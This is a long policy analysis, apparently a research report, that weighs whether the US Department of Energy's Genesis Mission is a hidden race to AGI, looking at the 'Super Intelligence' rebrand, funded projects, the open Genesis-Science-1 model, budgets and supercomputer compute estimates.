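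The origin of the name suggests otherwise. Trump had proposed it about a week earlier at the United Nations General Assembly, where he argued that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on his social media site, Truth Social, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that "super" won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes and that the order cites no other consultation. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026), an explainer for the news site Defense One, pointed out that Trump was rebranding AI with an existing technical term.

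The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that, for now, SI legally means whatever federal law already defines as AI. That definition, from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, covers any machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" to serve objectives set by people. It is so broad that an email spam filter would count as "Super Intelligence," because it makes predictions about messages for a purpose that people have chosen.

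Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep their old wording, so the Mission's founding order still refers to AI. Renaming the technology did not change the Mission's stated purpose.

The White House has also applied the new name to past policies. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a web page that tracks the change, reports that the fact sheet for the renaming order refers to the previous administration's "SI policies". The White House had simply replaced one term with the other, and nobody thinks that President Biden's officials had policies for an undisclosed superintelligence program.

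One passage in the renaming order does more than this. It states that today's frontier systems "increasingly represent not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Newsweek). This claim about the systems' growing capability suggests that the White House takes very advanced AI seriously. But the passage credits "American innovators" with the technology. It praises private companies' models and doesn't announce that the government will build one.

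### Did the Mission's work change with the word?

The Department of Energy announced Mission awards shortly before and after the renaming. In the title of its July 2026 announcement, the department said the first projects would "Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery". Its next announcement, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), came out on 8 October, nine days after Trump signed the renaming order. It covers 12 second-phase awards, worth $159 million in total, and six first-phase awards.

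The October projects are specialized scientific work. The company Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a digital twin of SPARC, its fusion demonstration device. A team led by the University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold and use it to train models that could help engineer hardier crops. Fermilab will design microchips that can survive in space and under heavy radiation. The University of California Irvine's project is meant to map and manage deep underground reservoirs for geothermal energy.

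The department's descriptions of these projects use the new term "SI", but many of the project titles, which would normally come from the researchers, still use "AI". The Irvine project is titled "Multi-agent AI Expert for Subsurface Reasoning and Optimization", but its description says it will establish "an SI platform". The San Diego project's description says the team will train "SI models" on RNA. Taken literally, this would mean a university was building superintelligences from molecular data. With "AI" in place of "SI", each description reads as an ordinary account of a science project.

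The timing supports the same conclusion. The department could not have invited, reviewed and selected new proposals in nine days, so the researchers must have designed these projects before the renaming. Gil also said the winning teams were continuing work they had already begun.

The October projects predate the new name, so they can't show whether it will influence what the department funds. The first call for proposals written after September 2026 will be a better test. If it funds work on particular scientific problems, as the earlier call did, only the name has changed. If it instead funds progress in general reasoning, or AI that improves its own successors, the work itself will have changed.

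### How the label affects the evidence

Agencies have adopted the term "Super Intelligence" unevenly. Giella found that officials had mostly complied by early December, but both it and "AI" still appeared on major departments' websites. Half of the 12 larger Energy Department projects announced in October had "AI" in their listings. On its page about Pax Silica, an initiative to strengthen the AI supply chain, the State Department calls the initiative its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times.

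Some of the change came slowly because the order set no date for it. On 2 October, according to Inside the Suits, the government's AI.gov website used "AI" 45 times and did not use "Super Intelligence". By 29 October, the site was titled "SI.gov" and no longer used "AI" at all. A researcher who counted "Super Intelligence" on federal websites that month would have seen what looked like a sudden surge of official interest in superintelligence, though staff had only edited the pages.

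The renaming has made official language less useful for detecting an AGI program. Before September 2026, a Department of Energy document that set superintelligence as a goal would have been strong evidence of one, because officials had no reason to use the word for anything else. Officials are now instructed to use the term for everything, so it is about equally likely to appear in an announcement about an AGI program and in one about geothermal wells. Its use therefore shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether such a program exists. A real superintelligence project would also be slightly easier to hide, since its name would no longer attract attention. Documents from the Mission's first ten months are still useful evidence because they predate the renaming.

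The same caution applies to new federal bodies with the phrase in their names. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, the Pentagon's research chief, and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. The intelligence chief's role might fit a secret AGI project, but the last two officials fit one less well, and none of the four is from the Energy Department. Giella, who calls the body a task force, reports that it recently issued guidance on AI compliance, which is a job for regulators.

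The label's meaning could still become more specific. The renaming order gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to send the president proposed legislation defining SI, including any changes to the legal definition of AI. He does not appear to have published a proposal by early December, but he may have met the deadline, because the order requires him only to send it to the president. On 6 December Newsweek was still using the old legal definition to explain the term.

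The content of that proposal could matter for the Mission, since Wiley expects the new definition to affect several laws, including the ones that authorize the Department of Energy's research. If the proposal only gives the existing definition a new name, the department's legal purposes will stay the same. If it defines SI as AI that surpasses people, and Congress then writes that definition into the department's research authority, the department could gain a legal mandate to pursue superintelligence in the usual sense.

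Congress would have to agree, and at least one member has objected to the name. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted in December that Congress would not use "SI" for AI in general. He made an exception for a frontier language model that had reached or come close to "the high bar of super intelligence".

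## What kinds of AI is the Mission building?

Researchers in the Genesis Mission train specialized models on scientific data and build agents that use those models with simulations and laboratory equipment. The agents are usually built on a company's general language model. Whether this work amounts to a race to AGI depends on what the Mission adds to the companies' models and whether it is starting to build general models of its own.

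### From raw data to the next experiment

The work starts with cleaning data. The national laboratories hold decades of measurements, often in formats that only the original team understands. The Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon), with staff from all the laboratories, supplies shared tools to the Mission's research teams. The Department of Energy's slide deck *What is ModCon?* (2026) defines data as "AI-ready" if a programmer can load it straight into a model and it comes with a description. ModCon is building a toolkit that uses a commercial coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's Codex, to do much of the conversion. By April 2026, researchers could search eight catalogs containing petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes).

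Most of the work of making existing datasets AI-ready still lies ahead. Gil told Wilkinson (2026) that it would take "a huge amount of effort" (*1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). CSIS had expected trouble from the start, because the laboratories run different computer networks and university scientists often keep their data on university systems. A government racing to build AGI would have little reason to put so much early effort into old instrument readings, since general models learn mostly from text and code.

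Researchers then train models on the cleaned data. Many of these models are surrogates, which quickly approximate slow simulations. For example, Sandia National Laboratories and a German partner built MALA, a surrogate that calculates how electrons behave in a material. The standard method can handle only a few hundred atoms in practice. According to the Department of Energy, researchers have used MALA on more than 100,000 atoms, and it ran over 5,000 times faster than the standard method on a 2,000-atom system. MALA, which won an award in 2023, is older work that the Mission has adopted.

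ModCon asked research teams which uses of AI they most needed. Surrogates were the most common answer, named by seven teams, while five named help with writing code and only two named generating hypotheses. Few teams had answered by April 2026, but their priorities suggest that they wanted faster tools.

The next step is to let agents choose what to test. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has an agent system that looks for ways to extract valuable minerals from waste. The agents pick the chemical conditions for an experiment, automated equipment helps run it, and the agents use the result to pick better conditions. The system has recovered magnesium from oilfield wastewater and samarium from old magnets. The department says the method can cut a search from months or years to days.

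In other projects the loop runs through a simulation or a slower laboratory process. Lawrence Livermore's BIND project is meant to design proteins that bind to one metal but not to others. Its team will train models on protein databases and quantum calculations, make the proteins that look most promising, measure how well they work, and use the measurements to improve the next designs. Computing can't replace these new measurements, and they limit how fast the loop can run.

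### What a particle-physics model can do

Fermilab, a particle-physics laboratory near Chicago, is working on TREASURE, a project that shows how narrow a scientific foundation model can be. Colliders smash particles together, and large detectors record the tracks and energy of what comes out. Physicists often analyze each experiment's data separately, but Fermilab is putting data from different detectors into a common form so that one model can learn from all of them.

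The "T" in TREASURE stands for "tokenized". A language model breaks a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In TREASURE, the tokens represent parts of a particle collision. Such a model typically trains by predicting hidden parts of the data, and so learns the patterns of collisions. Physicists can then adapt it to particular jobs. Fermilab wants to use it to measure the Higgs boson more precisely and to search for collisions that the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, does not explain.

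A model trained only on collision tokens could not read text, because its vocabulary contains no words, nor could it predict the weather or design a battery. With retraining, it might work on a new detector. On its *ModCon* page, Argonne National Laboratory describes a related team, From Quarks to Cosmos, and hopes the team's work will give industry a framework for using AI on massive datasets. Other fields could then use the method, but each would still have to train its own model.

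But if engineers connect a model like this to a language model, a physicist could ask a question in English, and an agent could call the particle model and explain the answer. ModCon is working on PRISM, a more integrated system meant to accept several kinds of scientific input, reason across them and hold a conversation about the results. PRISM is the closest of ModCon's own tools to a general reasoner, although its stated purpose is to answer complex scientific questions.

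### Hundreds of projects and one shared platform

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026) set out the original list in February 2026. In March, the department invited researchers to apply for funding and received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks, according to its *FACT SHEET* (2026) for the Mission's first anniversary.

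In July the Department of Energy chose 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organizations four, according to *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest is a three-year nuclear energy project. By October the portfolio had reached 297 projects at 369 institutions. The Mission's list of challenges has since grown to 33, as other agencies have joined.

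None of the projects that the department has described in any detail aims at general reasoning. Its October announcement, its page on the challenges and its anniversary fact sheet describe at least 15 funded projects, including designs for enzymes, controls for quantum sensors and a model meant to simulate up to a billion power-grid scenarios in a day. The department chose which projects to publicize, so these are not a random sample. Even if they were, nearly a fifth of the portfolio could have such an aim without any of those projects appearing in a sample of 15. The call for proposals is better evidence, because in it the department requested work on particular scientific problems. An applicant could still have hidden an AGI project in a proposal about power grids, but most of the awards went to small teams, which could not train a frontier model.

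The first public demonstration of the Platform was on 22 July 2026, about a month before the order's deadline. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reported that the audience in Washington watched a pre-recorded video after several delays, and some felt let down. The video showed a single login for laboratories, universities and companies. After logging in, a researcher could choose a company's frontier model through a "Model Access Gateway", connect it to laboratory datasets and simulation agents, and start work without waiting for a purchase order.

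Nothing in the video required a new general model. Gina Tourassi, who leads computing at Oak Ridge, said her colleagues had wanted to solve the problem of the single login, which had been both an administrative and a technical challenge.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that maintains nuclear weapons, calls a different project the first demonstration: Aires Tide, a test vehicle that its laboratories designed with AI and supercomputers and dropped from 32,000 feet over Utah in May (NNSA, 2026). NNSA says the vehicle cost a fifteenth as much as it would have with traditional manufacturing. Aires Tide is direct evidence that the Mission serves weapons engineering, but very little evidence about AGI, because engineers can speed up vehicle design with surrogates and 3D printing.

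### What "self-improving" means in the law

The most suggestive technical phrase connected with the Mission, "self-improving artificial intelligence models", comes from a large tax and spending law that Congress passed in July 2025, almost five months before Trump signed the order. Section 50404 of the law, reproduced on the legal site CustomsMobile, provided $150 million for "transformational artificial intelligence models", available until 30 September 2026. It requires the Energy Secretary to work with industry to clean up the laboratories' scientific data, and then to "initiate seed efforts" for self-improving models for science and engineering that run on those data.

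Many people expect superintelligence to come from AI that improves itself, so the phrase looks like an important clue. The order does not mention Section 50404. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025), in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, noted the omission but judged that the department's tasks under the order appear to align with the section. Still, a secret program is unlikely to be hidden there, because the law is public and the department openly asked for advice on how to carry it out.

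Congress defined "artificial intelligence" and "American science cloud" in the section but left "self-improving" undefined. The surrounding text points to scientific tools. Congress suggested using the data to develop better microchips, and it required the department to provide the models to the scientific community, through the cloud, for research on new energy technologies. A government that wanted to keep a self-improving AI away from China would not normally write that requirement into law. Still, the department could have interpreted the undefined term much more ambitiously, so what it built is better evidence than the wording.

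In December 2025 the department made awards for ModCon and the American Science Cloud, which insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025) describes as the cornerstone of the Platform's infrastructure. The main product of ModCon's team for self-improving models is software called APEIRON, which is meant to keep specialized models "synced to new experimental data and methods that emerge".

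Suppose a model predicts the intensity of an X-ray laser's pulses. Over several weeks, parts of the machine warm up or wear out, and the real pulses begin to differ from the predictions, which engineers call drift. APEIRON monitors the model for drift and triggers retraining on recent data when it finds it, after which the predictions should match the machine again. In April 2026 the basic software existed, and the team was still working on using it at scale.

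This is self-improvement, but only in a very limited sense. Retraining corrects the model's predictions about one machine, and can at best reduce its errors to the level of the measurement noise. It does not make the model better at improving itself. After ten rounds, it would still be a model of laser pulses, perhaps about as accurate as it was at the start.

AI that automates AI research would behave differently, because each model would help design a more capable successor. If every generation made AI research 1.5 times as productive (an invented figure), ten generations would make it about 58 times as productive. PolicyRisk's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* summarizes a bill on this kind of AI introduced by Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat. The bill would have a federal standards agency track AI systems that can do research and development on their own. The two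 federal texts use "self-improving" for very different things, and only Whitesides's use matches what people fear.

Some of ModCon's other work comes closer to automated AI research. Its agents prepare training data, examine the code of scientific models and look for weaknesses in them. Another ModCon team uses AI to help write and adapt the department's scientific software. Staff are also teaching researchers to use scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve with more data, more computing or a larger size. Frontier companies use scaling laws to plan their largest training runs.

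But the resulting models can't improve the AI that helps build them. If an agent running on Claude helps build a better fusion model, that model can't help build a better Claude, or even a better data-cleaning agent. A laboratory with limited time on a supercomputer also has an ordinary reason to use scaling laws, which is to avoid wasting that time.

The rest of ModCon's output is mostly shared resources. By April 2026 it had collected more than 330 "cards," each describing what a model or agent does and where it fails. The Department of Energy's *Transformational AI and Data* page also offers "skills" for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which connect it to scientific data and give it instructions for research tasks. When *Intro to AmSC for HEP* (Childers, 2026) introduced the cloud to particle physicists in May, access was still limited to the department's laboratories, which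 could transfer data, send jobs to three supercomputing centers and use company models.

### Could scientific agents become AGI by another route?

Someone could accept all of this and still argue that the Mission will lead to AGI. An agent that can do research from start to finish in dozens of fields needs very broad abilities. AI research involves much the same work as other computational science, so such an agent could probably do AI research too. The Mission would then have built what matters most in a race to superintelligence, whatever its officials intended.

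Los Alamos National Laboratory's Universal Research and Scientific Agent (URSA) fits this description fairly well, and the Platform now includes a version of it. Given a broad scientific objective, URSA's agents plan the research, search the literature, write and run programs, and revise their hypotheses. Researchers have already used it to search for new materials and to design fuel capsules for fusion experiments. Systems like this tend to rely on general models. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told the department in *A response to Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* that fine-tuned language and reasoning models are the best foundation for scientific models.

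The argument is right that research agents need general abilities and that the same agent could work on AI if someone told it to. Its weak point is the source of those abilities. In most of these systems, they all come from a general model that a company has already trained, and the laboratory adds instructions, tools and data. The model could still reason about almost anything without those additions.

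A test by ModCon's agent team illustrates this. The team used 2,048 nodes of Aurora, Argonne's largest supercomputer, to run many copies of Llama 3.3, a free language model from Meta. The copies processed 1.4 billion tokens in 35 minutes. This did not make the model more capable, because the team was running it, not training it.

The argument also applies to far too many organizations. A bank that gives a frontier model access to its records and lets it plan its own work has built much the same system as URSA, with different tools. If building such a system makes the Mission an AGI program, thousands of companies are running AGI programs too. URSA would also save little time for a future government that wanted agents to do AI research, because the government could get them from companies that already use their own models for this purpose.

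A better version of the argument is that the Mission speeds up general AI by supplying training tasks that companies lack. Models now learn many of their skills through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a checker grades the attempts, and training strengthens whatever worked. Good tasks and checkers for long scientific projects are hard to make because only experts know what a sound result looks like. The national laboratories employ thousands of those experts. If they wrote many such tasks and companies trained models on them, the models could become better at research in general, including AI research.

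This is plausible, and the Mission has begun to collect tasks of exactly this kind for a model of its own.

### Does the Mission train general models?

Defenders of the Mission can answer the suspicion that it is an AGI program by arguing that it mostly adapts companies' general models and trains none itself. Much of the evidence supports them. Slides from Lawrence Livermore (LLNL, 2026) describe the modeling work as combining "frontier industry capability" with the department's own expertise. *Argonne Unveils AI Inference Service for Research Community* (Jamison, 2026) describes a service that gives researchers access to models from Google, Meta and OpenAI. ModCon says it pursues research that the commercial market is unlikely to supply, a description that fits poorly with building a rival to ChatGPT.

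The reply needs one correction, because Mission teams do train models, including foundation models for fusion, the power grid and particle physics. The Institute for Progress concluded from the challenge descriptions that off-the-shelf language models alone would not be enough. This training is compatible with the defenders' main point, since none of these models is general.

Genesis-Science-1 is a more serious exception. On 7 August 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) launched an initiative to produce foundation models for science with open weights, which anyone can download and modify. Genesis-Science-1 is to be the first. The department plans to train it to carry out whole computing projects, from planning to final report, rather than to model a single scientific field. These projects would be in areas such as materials science, energy systems and the modernization of old scientific software.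 The model is meant to write programs in several languages, recover when a tool fails and change its approach when the evidence changes.

A model with those abilities would be general in much the same way that commercial coding agents are, so the claim that the Mission does not train general models is no longer quite true. The exception is limited because the developer is Arcee AI, a small American company, not the department. Arcee AI says in *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026) that it will secure the computing power, curate the training data and train the model. Scientists at the laboratories will supply reviewed material, define research tasks and judge the results.

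This arrangement gives the government some influence over a general model's training, but the second sign of an AGI race listed earlier also requires frontier scale, which Genesis-Science-1 is very unlikely to have. Arcee's largest earlier model, Trinity Large, has 400 billion weights but uses only some of them for each token. According to a Fortune headline linked from Arcee AI's *Building Open Intelligence* page, the company trained four models for $20 million. Frontier companies spend far more on a single leading model. Unless Arcee has suddenly gained access to vastly more computing power, its model will be some distance behind the frontier.

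The plans for the model lack other features of a race. Arcee will publish the weights and a technical report, so Chinese developers will be able to use the results. People will have to approve the model's decisions about safety, security, publication and the use of resources, and it will not get blanket access to the department's systems. The department and Arcee say they want the model because a laboratory may need to run one on its own computers, keep the same version for years and adapt it to a specialized field. A laboratory can't count on doing that with a model that a company controls and may withdraw.

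A second company, Reflection AI, could matter more. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reported in May that the company would supply customizable open models to the national laboratories. Reflection wants to build the most advanced open models in the United States, though it had not released a frontier model at the time. It will also use the department's computers as its models spread through Mission projects. Axios describes running and customizing finished models, which fits the usual pattern. If Reflection trained its next general model on those computers, the government would be directly supporting frontier development, but Axios does not report that.

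For Genesis-Science-1, the department is asking outside researchers for training data, reinforcement-learning tasks and automatic checkers. The Mission is most likely to contribute to general AI through this request, because good tasks can improve models other than the one they were written for. The Department of Energy (2026) is especially interested in scientific work that standard AI tests represent poorly. The initial areas do not include designing or training AI models. The department expects to invite new contributions every three months, so any later request for AI research tasks would probably appear in a public call.

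## Does the Mission have the money and computing power to race for AGI?

Training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialized chips running for months, and the money to buy or rent them. The Department of Energy is leaving Genesis-Science-1 to a small company, but it also plans to have some very large AI supercomputers of its own. Whether the Mission could join a race to AGI depends on how much of its money is new and who can use those machines.

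### New money, old money and pledges

The order provided no money, and CSIS pointed out that it relied on the Department of Energy to pay for the Mission by redeploying existing resources. The department has since created an Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum to run the Mission, but Congress gave that office nothing for fiscal 2026, according to the department's fiscal 2027 budget request, *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum*.

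The department funded the Mission anyway, awarding $320 million to build the Platform and offering almost $294 million more in its call for research proposals. The Institute for Progress (IFP) reports that most of this came from the department's regular annual budget, including existing Office of Science programs and funds that the laboratories set aside for their own research. The new money it identifies came from the 2025 tax and spending law, which provided $150 million for civilian AI models and $115 million for the nuclear weapons agency. Even if all $265 million went toward the $614 million total, more than half of that total would still come from regular science funding.

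Some scientists have worried about how the Mission affects other research. In his anniversary interview with Zhang, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to the Mission.

The largest funding figure for the Mission is also the vaguest. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) and *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) report that on 22 July 2026 Kratsios announced that federal agencies were committing more than $5 billion to the Mission. The money comes from around 15 agencies. Most of it is probably existing funding, because Congress had not passed any fiscal 2027 money for the Mission when Kratsios spoke, and agencies can't spend money that Congress hasn't given them. The examples also look like agencies' normal work. In one, researchers will look for the causes of chronic disease using data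 from the health department, the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Science Foundation.

Wilkinson says companies have pledged about $2.5 billion, in forms such as computing time and access to models. Little of this is likely to be cash. Microsoft's $60 million, for example, is $40 million in cloud computing and AI credits over three years and $20 million in engineering and other support. Burt calls it "a mere drop in the bucket".

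These figures can't simply be added together, because the $5 billion may already include some of the department's awards, and cloud credits can't be spent on researchers' salaries.

### What Congress refused to fund

In its 2027 budget, released in April 2026, the White House requested $1.2 billion for the Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, mainly for AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge. *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026) explained that the money would be repurposed from funds Congress had originally provided for hydrogen energy projects under President Biden. The same budget would have cut the Office of Science by $1.1 billion, or 13 percent, including small cuts to its mathematics and computing research.

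Both chambers rejected the $1.2 billion. House appropriators supported the Mission but wanted more detail about its costs and infrastructure needs, according to AGU (2026), a society of Earth and space scientists. They preferred to fund ordinary science. The House Appropriations Committee's *Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) would give the Office of Science $8.525 billion, some of it for the Mission. That is almost $1.4 billion more than the White House requested.

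The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own draft on 12 November. Wilkinson reports that the draft would allow at most about $467.8 million for Mission-related work across three of the department's offices. That is just under 1 percent of the department's fiscal 2026 funding, which the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* puts at $49.1 billion. In early December, Congress had not agreed on a final figure, and the department was running on a temporary extension of its 2026 funding that was due to expire on 11 December. Gil told Wilkinson that the Mission was "limited by funding".

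This is fairly good evidence against an open race. Republicans controlled both chambers, the president had compared the Mission to the Manhattan Project, and Congress still refused to pay for the computers. It is weaker evidence against a secret program, since officials hiding one would probably not request its funding in a public budget.

### How the sums compare

In February 2026 Amazon told investors that it expected to make about $200 billion in capital investments that year, an increase due mainly to AI. At that rate, Amazon would spend the Senate's $467.8 million in less than a day, the rejected $1.2 billion in a little over two days, and the agencies' $5 billion in about nine. IFP concluded that because industry spends far more on computing than the government can, the department should consider coordinating the work and reducing its risks instead of trying to lead alone.

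The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945, or roughly $35 billion in today's dollars, which is about seven times the agencies' $5 billion. The gap is much wider as a share of the economy. Even if the agencies spent all $5 billion in one year, that would be about 0.02 percent of national output, while Chessen and Martell put the wartime project at 0.4 percent a year.

The Mission's budget therefore fails the test of "money to match" by a wide margin. The Mission might still be able to train a frontier model, though. Companies spend most of their money on data centers that serve customers and on preparing for future models, and a single training run costs far less. The Mission may also get to use computers it did not pay for.

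### The supercomputers

The department has announced four main AI machines connected with this effort. The public can at least roughly estimate how many chips three of them use or would use, and the fourth is still years away.

| Machine | Laboratory | AI chips | Suppliers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | AMD; probably well under 25,000 | AMD and partners | Open since November 2026 |
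| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Nvidia and Oracle | Due in the first half of 2026; apparently late |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Nvidia and Oracle | No opening date in the original announcement |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD | AMD and Hewlett Packard Enterprise | Due in 2028 |

The chip counts for the Argonne machines come from the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*. NVIDIA (2025) gave the expected date for Equinox when it announced the partnership in October 2025, about a month before Trump signed the order. ITPro's *US Department of Energy's supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox* noted that Solstice had no date.

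In *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, Amir (2026) described Lux on 20 November as the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to go live, with uses ranging from nuclear fusion to weather prediction. If this is right, Equinox was still not open several months after its expected date. The upper limit for Lux in the table is a rough calculation. The department and AMD valued their partnership on Lux and Discovery at about $1 billion. If an installed AI chip costs $40,000, the whole sum would buy 25,000 chips, but some of it has to pay for Discovery.

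Solstice's ownership is less clear. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, wrote after the announcement that he could not tell who was paying for it, where it would be built or exactly what research it was for. The rejected $1.2 billion budget request could not have paid for its 100,000 Blackwell chips. That amount comes to $12,000 per chip, much less than a Blackwell costs, and the money was meant for several machines and operating expenses. Nvidia, Oracle or other investors would probably have to supply much of the capital and would presumably want some of the computing time in return.

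The White House and Zhang also count the machines differently. The White House's *Department of Energy*, a chapter of the president's 2027 budget, refers to "seven AI supercomputers" at the two laboratories, while Zhang names only Lux, Equinox and Solstice. Lockwood lists three more Nvidia systems, Tara, Minerva and Janus, about which little is public. Those three and Discovery bring the total to seven, which is probably where the budget's number comes from, so it need not imply a hidden machine.

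One phrase in the announcements does support the suspicion of an AGI program. According to DBTA's *NVIDIA and Oracle Collaborate on US Department of Energy's Largest AI Supercomputer*, Solstice and Equinox will let researchers "develop and train new frontier models" for open science. The ability to train such models matters most in a race to AGI. However, the phrase appears in promotional material for a chip sale, companies use "frontier" loosely, and "open science" suggests that researchers would share the results. Still, someone planned for these machines to train large models, so it is worth calculating how large those models could be.

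### How large a model could they train?

The compute used in a training run is the product of four numbers:

compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds

The speed of each chip is the easiest number to get wrong. Nvidia advertises a combined 2,200 exaflops of "AI performance" for Solstice and Equinox, or 2.2 × 10^21 operations per second. That is 2 × 10^16 operations per second for each of their 110,000 chips. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* warned that the total needed "a little decoding", because the standard supercomputer ranking uses a much more demanding kind of arithmetic.

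The advertised speed assumes that the chip works with very short, 4-bit numbers and can skip many calculations that involve zeros. Developers usually can't rely on skipping zeros when they train a large model, which cuts the speed in half. They also tend to use longer numbers for accuracy. Moving from 4-bit to 8-bit numbers halves the speed again, and moving to 16-bit numbers halves it once more, to 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second, an eighth of the advertised speed.

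Utilization is the share of this speed that a training run achieves in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and 40 percent is a reasonable figure for a well-run job. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds. If the department reserved all of Solstice for one model, the run would use:

100,000 × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP

Equinox, with a tenth as many chips, would perform 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP in the same time. Training with 8-bit numbers could double both totals.

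Companies rarely publish the training compute of their best models, so any comparison with the frontier is approximate. One estimate can be based on the forecast Hastings-Woodhouse cites, of models with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 by 2030. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Reaching 10,000 times that amount in seven years would take steady growth of about 3.7 times a year, which gives roughly 10^27 FLOP for 2026. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, a leading model from July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the same trend. The largest training runs of 2026 could easily be a few times above that trend.

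A frontier training run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 116 days on Solstice and more than three years on Equinox, by which time the model would be badly out of date. The department could therefore train a model near the 2026 frontier on Solstice if it reserved the whole machine for several months. Equinox is too slow, and so is Lux unless it is far larger than its cost suggests.

Solstice's advantage will shrink while it remains unfinished. If the computation used in frontier training runs keeps growing by a factor of 3.7 each year, a frontier run in 2027 would take Solstice about 14 months. Private companies are also building much larger sites. In July 2025 Elon Musk said that the first batch for Colossus 2, his company xAI's data center in Tennessee, would be 550,000 chips of the same Blackwell generation. Solstice and Equinox together would have a fifth as many.

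### Could the Mission rent what it lacks?

The same calculation gives an approximate price for a frontier run. Running 100,000 chips for 90 days uses 216 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, this would cost about $650 million. The Senate's proposed $467.8 million would pay for less than three-quarters of one run, but the agencies' $5 billion would pay for more than seven such runs.

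The Mission could rent the chips for a single frontier-scale run if officials canceled enough other work and the money's legal restrictions allowed it. But a race requires much more than one run. Developers need computing power for the experiments they use to design the run, and they need to start on a larger successor within months. They also need people who know how to do this. CSIS observed that such skills are scarce in the federal workforce and that companies pay far more for them. A team without that experience could easily waste much of its computing time on a first attempt and produce a model well behind the frontier.

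Individual Mission projects have much less money and computing power. The 12 large awards that the department announced in October average about $13 million. A team that spent its entire award renting chips at $3 per chip per hour could train a model with about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, somewhat less than GPT-4 needed. A project that used 5 percent of Solstice for 90 days would get about 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is twice GPT-4's total but about a twenty-fifth of a 2026 frontier training run. That is plenty to train a very large model of proteins or the power grid.

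### Is anyone reserving the machines?

The best evidence would be a list of which projects get time on each machine and how much. The department awards much of the time on its older flagship supercomputers through annual competitions and publishes the winners. No comparable public list has appeared for Solstice or Equinox, so no record directly shows whether time on either machine is reserved for a general model.

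Indirect evidence suggests that many teams will share the machines. According to IFP, the description of the Mission's nuclear cleanup challenge includes plans to use Equinox. In October 2026, Argonne held a hackathon to help Mission award teams connect their research to the Platform, and offered them computing resources and technical advice. Lux's advertised uses cover several sciences. A government that wanted these machines for one very large training run would have little reason to promise them to so many people.

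Solstice deserves the most attention because it is the only announced Argonne machine that could come close to the computing power needed for a frontier training run, and it has the least public information. A machine with 100,000 Blackwell chips would need roughly 200 megawatts, so its construction should show up in power contracts and building permits. Even if ordinary science teams still could not get time on it long after it opened, the reason might be commercial. For example, Oracle might own most of the machine and rent it to a frontier company to train the company's own model. That would be a state program only if federal officials directed the work.

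### Could the government take over private computers?

Someone could object that these calculations and the Mission's small budget don't show what the state could do, because a government doesn't need to own a frontier-scale computer if it can take control of one. In an emergency, the president might use the Defense Production Act to claim a cloud company's chips, which could give the government several times as much computing power as Solstice.

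The objection is right that the state could take over companies' machines, but the order adds nothing to the president's power to do so. The Mission would matter if it made a takeover much easier, for example by giving officials the staff and software to use the seized machines. So far, its researchers have mostly run companies' finished models and trained smaller scientific ones. That experience is useful but falls well short of what training a frontier model requires. The government would also have to take over the companies' research teams or persuade them to cooperate.

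A takeover would also sacrifice security, one of the main benefits of a state project. The government would get its chips quickly, but it would train its most valuable model in the kind of existing data center that the Harrises' sources doubted anyone could secure.

Officials also couldn't do this quietly. Cloud companies have sold much of their capacity in advance, so customers would notice if a large block of chips disappeared, and some would sue. Renting the chips under an ordinary contract would attract less attention and avoid the legal fight, but each run would still cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Congress has so far been reluctant to give the Mission even that much for all its work in a year.

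## What do the agreements with frontier AI companies give each side?

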